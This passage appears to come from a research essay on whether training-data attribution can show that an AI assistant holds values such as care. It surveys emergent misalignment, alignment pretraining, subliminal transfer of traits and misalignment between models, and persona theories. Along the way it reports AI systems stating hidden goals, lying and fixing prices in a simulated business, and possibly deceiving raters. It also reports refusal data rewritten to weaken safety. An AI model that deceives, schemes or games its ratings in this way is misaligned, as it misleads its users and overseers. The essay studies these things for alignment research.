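One way to test whether models learn from implied intent is to keep the harmful content and change its apparent purpose. Earlier researchers largely prevented emergent misalignment this way, by presenting insecure code as educational. Nadaf compared how plain insecure code and the same code presented as security course material affected the model at the first step of training. For each test question, Nadaf used the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, a margin like the one in Dai and colleagues' grammar study.

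The dot product of the margin's gradient with the direction of the first training step shows whether that step favors the misaligned answer. This is close to the simplest influence score, the gradient dot product, except that the optimizer's first step keeps only the sign of each entry in the training gradient.

Plain insecure code pushed harder toward misalignment than the course version on 69 percent of the 75 groups of test prompts. The difference was small, about 7 percent of the push the two versions shared. After 375 steps of training, it did not appear in the models' answers. Models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the course version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. So in this model, only the gradients provide evidence of learning from intent.

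A comparison with other data is more troubling for attribution. After adjusting for gradient size, ordinary harmless conversations scored higher than insecure code for pushing the model toward misalignment (0.0233 against 0.0192), and insecure code paired with the wrong prompts scored higher still. Actual training did distinguish harmful from harmless data in a separate experiment, where a harmful mixture from four domains made 26.9 percent of answers misaligned and a harmless mixture only 1.0 percent. Nadaf used no curvature correction for the first-step comparison, so a method that includes one, such as EK-FAC, might do better.

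### Adding and filtering pretraining documents

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying the pretraining documents about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed about 9 percent of the pretraining documents, using a list of blocked terms to filter out most discussion of AI along with stories about hostile machines. For two more, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary text, amounting to about 1 percent of the total. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations, and the other's showed them behaving well. These documents included news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction.

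The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose, as an AI assistant, between an aligned and a misaligned action. Some scenarios came from articles for which they had generated matching synthetic documents. Others came from textbooks they had kept out of that process.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
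| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI taught something that applied beyond the scenarios they described. Most were not conversations, so a document doesn't need a question-and-answer format to affect an assistant's choices. However, language models wrote all of the added documents, so their typical phrasing could still account for some of the effect. The filtering result avoids this problem because it came from removing existing web text. But a model trained on little text about AI may not have learned what makes a misaligned option, such as avoiding shutdown, appealing.

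Even the textbook questions don't fully separate theme from wording, because they cover the same risks as the added documents, such as deception and seeking power, and presumably share much of their vocabulary. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model per condition. Their test asked models to choose the better of two written options, which is much easier than behaving well in a long conversation.

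All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and then 270,000 preference pairs. With a prompt asking the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with documents about aligned AI made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model with unchanged text. So the pretraining documents still had a large effect after post-training. The benefit didn't depend on adding the documents early. In a comparison of post-trained models, the rate of misaligned choices was 13.2 percent when the researchers added the documents throughout pretraining and 15.2 percent when they added about a tenth as much synthetic text in the last 1 percent of base training. The positive documents did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned on harmful data.

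Before post-training, the model trained with documents about misaligned AI made more misaligned choices than the model trained on unchanged text, but afterward it unexpectedly made fewer. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. Influence scores computed on a pretrained model, such as those from 2023, may therefore not show how a document affects the finished assistant. A story about a scheming machine could have a positive score for scheming in the pretrained model and still make the assistant less likely to scheme. Similarly, a cruel letter might make a cold reply more likely at first but later help the model learn to distinguish coldness from care during preference training.

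### Keeping the prompt and rewriting the answer

A fine-tuning example's influence score doesn't show whether the situation or the response matters. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* separates the two to some extent. The researchers used EK-FAC to find the examples that most affected whether a model declines questions it cannot answer, such as when AI will take over the world. They selected 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning data from either end of the ranking, then retrained four models after deleting those examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the prompts and rewriting the answers.

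Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, even though influence scores are supposed to predict the effects of these changes. Rewriting the answers worked much better, as replacing answers had in Google DeepMind's experiments. The models declined to respond more often when the new answers declined, and less often when the new answers attempted a response. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

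They repeated the experiment with harmful requests, using OLMo2-7B. On HarmBench, a standard test, the original model scored 0.84 for safe behavior. Deleting the examples ranked as most influential for refusal lowered the score only to 0.83, but rewriting their answers to comply lowered it to 0.42. Rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.63. On another test, with more elaborate attempts to get around the model's restrictions, rewriting the selected examples and rewriting random ones led to similar scores (0.33 and 0.35), so choosing examples by influence did not consistently have a larger effect.

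These results suggest that influence scores can identify situations in which a model learns a behavior, even when they predict the effect of deletion badly. They don't show whether the model connects those situations by concept or by wording. For example, one highly ranked example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Like the question about an AI takeover, it has no available answer, but both responses also begin with "I cannot provide".

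### Traits in meaningless numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible relation to it. They prompted a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing anything that didn't fit a strict format, they fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists, and its preference for owls increased substantially. The same happened with other animals and with trees. A misaligned teacher could also pass on its misalignment through numbers or correct solutions to math problems.

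The researchers read many examples and used language models as classifiers, but neither method reliably revealed the trait, so the effect was not due to obvious clues in the data. Whether the trait transferred depended on which models were used as teacher and student. A teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed its preference to a student based on the same model but not to one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, probably because both were developed from the same earlier model.

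Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about models with the same starting parameters, θ₀. A simplified version shows why the content of the data matters so little. Suppose a small change, Δ, gave the teacher its love of owls, so that its parameters are θ₀ + Δ. On any input x, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) is the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one small gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters change by ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The dot product of this change with Δ is

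η Δᵀ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ = η‖J(x)Δ‖²

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whether x is a list of numbers or text praising owls. The argument applies only when the student and teacher share a starting point and the step is small, and it doesn't guarantee that the student will pick up any particular trait.

### How general the effect is

According to Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026, the mechanism is still unclear and the traits studied were simple. Later research has extended the effect in some ways and restricted it in others. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that student models can also acquire abilities. In one test, a student counted letters correctly 44.1 percent of the time, compared with 27.3 percent for the original model.

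In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on how researchers fine-tune the student. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The transfer was strongest with an intermediate number of added parameters and disappeared when the researchers trained all the original parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but in 12.9 percent when the system prompt was empty. The original model mentioned them in 8.9 percent.

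The title's claim now looks too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo found transfer in a 160-million-parameter model when they trained all of its parameters. Transfer also occurred when teacher and student had different starting points, but it was much weaker. When the two were copies of the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students showed a stronger preference than every control, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both initial parameters and data order, 19 percent did, with a median gain of 0.8 percentage points. The researchers also found transfer between Pythia and OLMo models.

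Tang and colleagues also identified part of the signal. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists retained 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. Earlier studies with related tests found that little transfer remained, so the explanation may vary between models.

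### What a reader of the top documents can miss

Most attribution studies end with someone reading the highest-ranked documents and deciding what they have in common with the answer. Subliminal learning shows that this step can fail even when the scores are correct. A list of numbers could have a positive influence on a preference for owls, and a reader would dismiss it as noise. If the signal is in how often each number appears across 10,000 lists, reading any single list may not reveal it. A statistical comparison with a control teacher's lists would be more useful.

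The same could happen with kindness, because developers often train assistants on text written by other models. If a warm assistant wrote worked solutions to math problems, a closely related student model might become warmer after training on them, even if a reader would find nothing comforting in the solutions. This may be one reason some of the habits that Rosser and Lee studied appeared even after training only on coding problems, though the effect would probably be weak unless the model that wrote the solutions was closely related to the student.

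This problem is less likely to affect the 2023 results, since people rather than a teacher model presumably wrote most of the pretraining documents. Texts that share a theme but teach the model nothing could still mislead readers of those documents. This was true of Vetter and colleagues' human-written documents, which shared a theme but taught the model nothing when used for fine-tuning.

### Concept, phrasing or neither

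The case for a shared concept rests mainly on Nadaf's intervention and on the harmful themes that carried over between the two Gemma models. The textbook questions in Tice and colleagues' study add some support, subject to the reservation about vocabulary. The poor results from human documents suggest that format or phrasing matters, because the synthetic pairs came from the same sources and worked better. But pairs based on villain stories did more harm than pairs based on random text, so phrasing can't be the whole explanation.

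Subliminal learning fits neither account, because the number lists contain no idea of an owl and no words about one, and the transfer between related models depends on what their parameters have in common. The reversal after post-training in Tice and colleagues' study also fits both accounts poorly, since the documents about misaligned AI had the theme and vocabulary of misalignment but left the finished assistant better behaved. All of this evidence concerns misbehavior, refusal, simple preferences or choices about AI safety, and a concept of care may behave differently.

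## From related documents to internalized values, premise by premise

Suppose researchers traced the reply to the bereaved user and found the nurse scene, the Korean advice column and hundreds of similar texts at the top of the ranking. Someone might conclude that care is one of the assistant's internalized values. An internalized value is a disposition that guides a model's choices across varied situations, as opposed to an ability to describe or imitate that disposition. To get from the documents to such a value, we need five premises:

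1. The top-ranked documents really made the caring answer more likely.
2. In large models, these documents match the answer in theme, not in wording.
3. A document can have this kind of influence only if the model has a representation common to the document and the answer.
4. What holds for the pretrained model also holds for the preference-trained assistant.
5. The representation works as a value in the assistant, and not only as a means of depicting care.

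If all five premises are true, the caring answer rests on an internalized value. In its summary of the 2023 research, Anthropic goes only as far as the third premise, attributing concepts to the model but not values.

An argument with this many steps can easily seem stronger than it is. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent. That isn't the probability of the conclusion, though, because an assistant could have the value even if this argument for it fails.

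### Whether the documents contributed through their theme

The first premise is about what happened during training, which influence scores don't directly measure. Grosse and colleagues computed high scores for their sentences about Zorald Pfaff, which were never in the training data and so could not have taught the model anything.

The best support for the premise comes from groups of documents. When Dai and colleagues removed the sentences with the most influence on a grammatical preference and retrained their models, the preference weakened. The controlled evaluation by Sindlinger and colleagues found weaker support for the scores of individual sentences, but averages over many sentences usually had the right direction. An argument about care only requires that caring documents contributed as a group, so it can hold even if many individual scores are wrong. It can also hold despite the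 method's failure to represent large reorganizations inside a model, because that failure would hide some documents that mattered but wouldn't by itself rank irrelevant ones highest.

The second premise is too strong. The 52-billion-parameter model's documents for the shutdown refusal included some surface matches, and none of the 2023 queries was a condolence. Grosse and colleagues were also unsure how far their conclusions applied to the assistant that wrote the answers, because it was larger than any model they analyzed.

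However, the argument needs only a weaker premise, that some documents have an influence shared wording can't explain. The Korean and Turkish translations of the shutdown query are good evidence that such documents exist. Assuming that a condolence would have them too is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, since the later studies found abstract matches for answers that depend more on a method than on a fact.

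### What a document and an answer have to share

There is a mathematical reason to accept the third premise. For one token in one layer, the gradient is the product of the incoming activations *a* and the returning signal *b*, which shows how the layer's output would have to change to make the token more likely. If we leave out curvature, the influence of a document's token z on an answer's token q through this layer is

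(a_q · a_z) × (b_q · b_z)

This product is zero unless the activations overlap and a similar change in the layer's output would affect both predictions. It is also positive when both dot products are negative, so opposites can count as overlap. The full score adds up these products over all pairs of tokens and all layers, so the model's processing of a high-scoring document must have something in common with its processing of the answer.

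The formula doesn't identify which features two texts share. In an invented example, a layer has only two activations, one that is high when somebody needs help and one that is high when the text responds to a message. The assistant's condolence has activations of (1, 2), the nurse scene has (2, 0), and a customer-service reply about a late parcel has (0, 3). If the backward signals are the same, the nurse scene's influence is 1 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 2 and the parcel reply's is 1 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6. The parcel reply has three times the influence because of its dialogue format. A gentle tone or a hospital setting could also raise a document's influence in this way.

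The influential documents have no common format or genre, but each might still overlap with the condolence on the surface. The nurse scene, which is fiction, might do so through a dying father, the Korean column through its format as an exchange of letters, and the story of the neighbor who clears a man's drive, which could have come from a local newspaper, through an offer of practical help. For the top documents behind the shutdown refusal, Grosse and colleagues could name one common theme, a desire to go on living or operating. Researchers would have to find a similar common theme for the documents behind the condolence.

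A training document and an answer can also share a representation that the model doesn't rely on to write the answer. The gradient for a weight depends on the activity at its input and the signal at its output, but not directly on the weight's current size. If the model represented the user's need while writing the condolence, that representation could contribute to the score even if the weight connecting it to the comforting words were zero. The score would then show that the model could learn to use the representation, not that it already does. Such a missing connection seems unlikely for a theme as common as care, since thousands of similar documents would already have strengthened it during pretraining.

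But fine-tuning can leave a concept unused. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, the researcher Quintin Pope describes models that learn in pretraining to represent whether one sentence implies another. When such a model is fine-tuned to judge this, its answers sometimes depend instead on how many words the two sentences share. It then does perfectly on the training data but fails on new kinds of examples. Whether the model uses the concept or the word overlap depends on the fine-tuning data. Similarly, an assistant could represent that a user is grieving but offer comfort only when the word "died" appears.

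### From the pretrained model to the assistant

The fourth premise goes beyond what Grosse and colleagues claim, because their scores concern only the model before fine-tuning. A pretrained model gives some probability to a kind reply because many people write kind replies. It also gives some to a joke, a change of subject or a sermon. Preference training helps determine which of these the user sees.

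In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the best case for a connection between pretraining and later training. They argue that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, because predicting text requires it. In one example, the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To write a plausible continuation, the model has to track what each of them knows and wants. Later training then selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. On this view, the Assistant's way of comforting users comes partly from people in the pretraining data who comforted others.

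Several findings fit this account. Sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually still work on the finished assistant, which suggests that the model's features have kept roughly the same meanings. Marks and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a direction in models' activations that corresponds to behaving like an assistant. The same direction exists in the pretrained versions, where it seems to represent helpful professionals.

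Even themes from pretraining documents can survive later training. When Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a private thought for Claude Opus 4 about keeping its "secret goal" hidden, the model continued it by giving the goal as making paperclips. Anthropic is unlikely to have rewarded this answer in training, so the model probably got the idea from writing about dangerous AI, as the 52-billion-parameter model apparently did in 2023.

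Marks and colleagues point out that this evidence may be biased. If representations that persist from pretraining are easier to interpret than new ones, researchers will mostly find the old ones. It is also unclear how much later training adds. One study they cite found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining, but another found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

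One of their own experiments shows a preference that the pretrained model mostly lacked, so attribution on that model could not have explained it. They wrote a user's message that assigned one of two tasks by coin flip. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant a program to work out how to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants with different tasks, it consistently favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its pretrained version typically gave each outcome about 50 percent.

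The fourth premise therefore combines a well-supported claim with a poorly supported one. A concept of care learned in pretraining probably survives in the assistant, but it is less certain that the same documents still matter as much. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, documents about well-behaved AI still improved the assistant's choices after post-training, but that experiment was about AI safety, not comfort.

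Condolences may be a special case. Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations can move a model's activations away from those typical of an assistant and make it behave less like one. If that happens with a grieving user, the reply may depend more on characters from pretraining than an answer about code does. This is speculative, but if the model drifted toward an unkind character, its reply could hurt the user.

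### Depicting care and having it as a value

The imitation objection to the fifth premise is that a language model may have a concept of care and portray it well without valuing it. A novelist needs such a concept to write both a tender nurse and a cruel one. A confidence trickster needs it even more, because he has to work out what a lonely widow wants to hear. Neither has to value care to portray it well. If a model is in the same position, thematic documents would show where it learned to portray care, but not whether care guides its choices.

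This objection is stronger for language models than for most people because the models can portray almost anyone. Pope says that GPT models arguably have broader values than humans, since they can act on whatever values the prompt suggests. The model that consoles the bereaved user could also write a villain's letter mocking her. The nurse scene might rank high as an influence on both texts, because writing a hurtful letter also requires understanding what would comfort her.

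Grosse and colleagues mention the extreme possibility that a model that doesn't share human values deliberately gives the answers users would associate with a harmless AI. They considered this very unlikely for the models of 2023 but hard to rule out directly. Such a model's influential documents might look the same as a sincere model's. They might include texts about manipulation, but the absence of such texts would prove little, just as the absence of texts about complicated plans proved little in 2023.

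One reply is that the care belongs to the character. Marks and colleagues think it may be a mistake to attribute values to a language model, but sensible to attribute them to the characters it simulates, as readers do with Linda and David. If the Assistant is a stable character who cares about people, imitation is just how the software produces that character. This reply works only if nothing behind the character has goals of its own. Marks and colleagues describe several views on whether anything does, and the last column of the table applies those views to the condolence.

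| View | What might have goals besides the Assistant | What the condolence could reflect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating system | Nothing, since the model only runs the simulation | The Assistant's care |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses between characters | A warm character, chosen because warmth keeps users talking |
| Actor | Another humanlike character who is playing the Assistant | The Assistant's care, unless the actor distorts the part |
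| Author | The implied author of a story about the Assistant | Care that the story may later corrupt |
| Shoggoth (an alien creature wearing a mask) | The model itself, with goals unlike a person's | A performance that serves those goals |

Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right. They see it as evidence against the shoggoth view that finished models mostly behave like pretrained ones outside a chat. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file. The coin-flip experiment makes this evidence less clear-cut, because the assistant's preferences affected text that was supposed to come from the user. Influence scores don't help to choose between the five views, since all are compatible with thematic documents ranking highest.

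Even a sincere character might care only in some situations. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with instructions to maximize profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. This suggests that we can't infer how the assistant will treat people in general from how it treats the bereaved. People can also be ruthless at work and gentle at a funeral, so the result doesn't show that the assistant's condolences are insincere.

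Another reply is that people also learn to care partly by imitation. A child copies what her parents say to a crying friend long before she understands it, and we don't conclude that her kindness as an adult is fake. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that imitation rules out a value, but it gives no reason to think that a particular model has made the same transition from imitation to caring.

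Marks and colleagues use a comparison to show why this step is uncertain. A child praised for picking on classmates learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully on stage learns to act, though their behavior may look much the same. An assistant rewarded for kind replies could likewise learn either to be kind or to play a kind assistant.

### Updating on thematic documents

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far thematic documents can take us. Suppose there are three explanations of a caring answer: surface matching, skilled imitation that uses a concept of care without valuing it, and an internalized value. Before the search, we consider them equally likely. We then find thematic documents at the top of the ranking. We think surface matching would produce this result with probability 0.1, and each of the others with probability 0.9. By Bayes' theorem, the probability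 of an internalized value is now

(1/3 × 0.9) / (1/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.9) = 0.9 / 1.9 ≈ 0.47

| Explanation | Before the search | Chance of thematic documents | After the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surface matching | 33% | 0.1 | 5% |
| Skilled imitation | 33% | 0.9 | 47% |
| Internalized value | 33% | 0.9 | 47% |

The evidence counts heavily against surface matching. It raises the probability of an internalized value from 33 to 47 percent, but it raises the probability of skilled imitation by the same amount, so it does not favor one over the other. Repeating the search with other condolences would eventually push the probability of surface matching close to zero and leave the other two at 50 percent each.

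People who start with different opinions about whether imitation or a value is more likely will keep them. Someone who begins with 60 percent on imitation, 10 percent on a value and 30 percent on surface matching ends with about 82 percent on imitation and 14 percent on a value, which is still a ratio of six to one. Only an observation that is more likely under one of these two explanations than the other could change that ratio.

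The figure of 0.1 may also be too low. Readers can mistake a shared format for a shared theme, so a model that relies on surface matching could produce a list that looks thematic more than 10 percent of the time. If the probability were 0.4, surface matching would still have an 18 percent chance of being correct after the search, and each of the others would have a 41 percent chance.

### What surface matches would show

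Suppose the search returns only surface matches, such as the tax firm's advertisement. Given the probabilities in the table, the probability of surface matching would rise to 82 percent, and that of an internalized value would fall to 9 percent. But 0.9 is too high for a condolence, because condolences are largely stock phrases. A kind person at a funeral goes over to the widow out of kindness, but she says "I'm so sorry for your loss" mostly because that is what people say.

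A score for the log-probability of the whole reply depends on all of those conventional words, so for a reply this formulaic, attribution might find thematic documents only half the time even if the model has a concept of care. If we use 0.5 instead of 0.9 for both imitation and a value, finding only surface matches raises the probability of surface matching to 47 percent and leaves the other two at 26 percent each. Finding thematic documents would still reduce the probability of surface matching to 9 percent. For a conventional condolence, then, thematic matches are fairly strong evidence against surface matching, but their absence is weak evidence for it.

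A search limited to pretraining documents could also miss a value the assistant acquired later. If preference training taught the assistant when to offer comfort, and pretraining supplied only the phrases, the search would return documents containing those phrases.

### Shard theory

Shard theory, developed by Pope and Alex Turner, is an account of what a value is and how a learning system could acquire one. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a researcher, describes human values as influences, which Pope and Turner call shards, that affect decisions when particular contexts activate them. A shard forms through reinforcement. When a friend smiles, for example, a person's reward center responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts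 then come more readily in similar situations. A person has many shards, which can conflict, as when someone wants to visit a friend but also wants to sleep.

In an encyclopedia entry on the theory, Udell and Noosphere89 apply the same definition to artificial networks. A shard in a network is a computation that activates in certain contexts and steers behavior. If training reinforces the behavior, the shard becomes more likely to activate in similar contexts.

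Under this definition, a value doesn't have to operate everywhere. An assistant could have a care shard that steers its reply toward what would help when someone is in trouble, even if the shard stays inactive in a simulated business. This makes the fifth premise easier to satisfy. But when a confidence trickster notices that the widow is lonely, his money shard is active and uses his concept of care. The scores for a condolence may likewise show that the assistant has a concept of care without showing which shard is using it.

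Shard theory may be incomplete. Bose (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compares it with research on human learning and finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning. Bose also finds that it leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less tied to particular situations. For example, someone might read an argument, decide that strangers deserve as much patience as friends, and then act on this in situations where nobody has ever rewarded her for it.

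Something similar can happen in language models. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training had included no demonstrations of this. So a statement about how an assistant behaves can change a model's behavior without any examples of that behavior. The essay on what friends owe to the grieving could affect a model in the same way if the model learned to treat it as a description of the kind of character it was supposed to be.

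### What optimists and critics can claim

In the interview, Pope argues that OpenAI trains its GPT models in a way quite similar to how human values form. He therefore rejects the view that getting a model to say the right things is "fake" alignment research. He also reports testing successive models with questions that he thinks were not in their training data. In one, an AI considers performing experimental brain surgery on a person and first simulates how the person would react. The simulated person loves the result, but would never have agreed to the surgery beforehand. In the older models' answers, the surgery went ahead, while GPT-4's answer treated the drastic change in preferences as a reason for concern.

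In another question, Pope offered the model a button that would make it hate humans, with a fallacious argument for pressing it. A model from shortly before GPT-4 refused but didn't identify the flaw in the argument. These are informal tests by one person. The refusal also shows why a decent answer is weak evidence of a value, since the model gave one without the right reason.

Pope gave this interview two months before Grosse and colleagues published their results, so using them to support his view is an inference. An optimist could reasonably argue that preference training can reinforce concern for people only if the model already represents people as needing something. Thematic matches suggest that large models do. If they use the same representation for nurses, neighbors and advice columns, training on a few kinds of kindness might strengthen many others.

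But the optimist can't claim much more than this, because on Pope's account values come from learning to predict data combined with reinforcement, and the 2023 scores cover only the prediction stage. Pope also concedes that shard theory can't rule out an evil AI, since it also has to account for evil humans.

Pope later wrote an essay with Nora Belrose called "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, is much more pessimistic. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* raises an objection that bears directly on the fifth premise. It accepts that an AI will find it easy to predict what people want. The worry is that the AI will care about things that match our wishes during training but stop matching them when conditions and abilities change. It compares this to birth control,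 which people invented because they wanted something other than more descendants, even though they understood well enough what leads to having more.

Although this objection isn't about attribution, it implies that a critic of this kind should expect thematic documents as much as an optimist does, because a model that easily predicts what people want would have a rich concept of care. In the example with three explanations, the critic would accept the 0.9 for skilled imitation and the optimist would accept the 0.9 for an internalized value, so finding thematic documents would not reduce their disagreement.

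The interviewer, Daniel Filan, notes that people who rate answers make mistakes, so a model might learn to get high ratings instead of doing what is good. Pope agrees that training produces what people rate highly, but argues that consistent honesty is simpler to learn than selective deception, because a selective deceiver has to keep estimating whether the person will notice. Filan replies that always seeking the highest rating could be a simple rule too.

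An assistant that wanted a good rating and one that wanted the user to be all right would write the same condolence. Their replies might differ if the user later asked them to agree that drinking every night is a healthy way to grieve, since only the first might agree. The training documents that influenced the condolence would probably look the same for both assistants.

Some doubt that safety requires humanlike motives. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* compares AI systems to image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no human would but can still be reliable enough to use. An assistant with odd motives might likewise comfort people dependably, and many users would be satisfied with that. But the essay also calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on AI systems to turn down opportunities for power if they are smarter than humans and have strange drives. The fifth premise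 therefore matters less for an assistant that only writes condolences than for one that people trust with much more.
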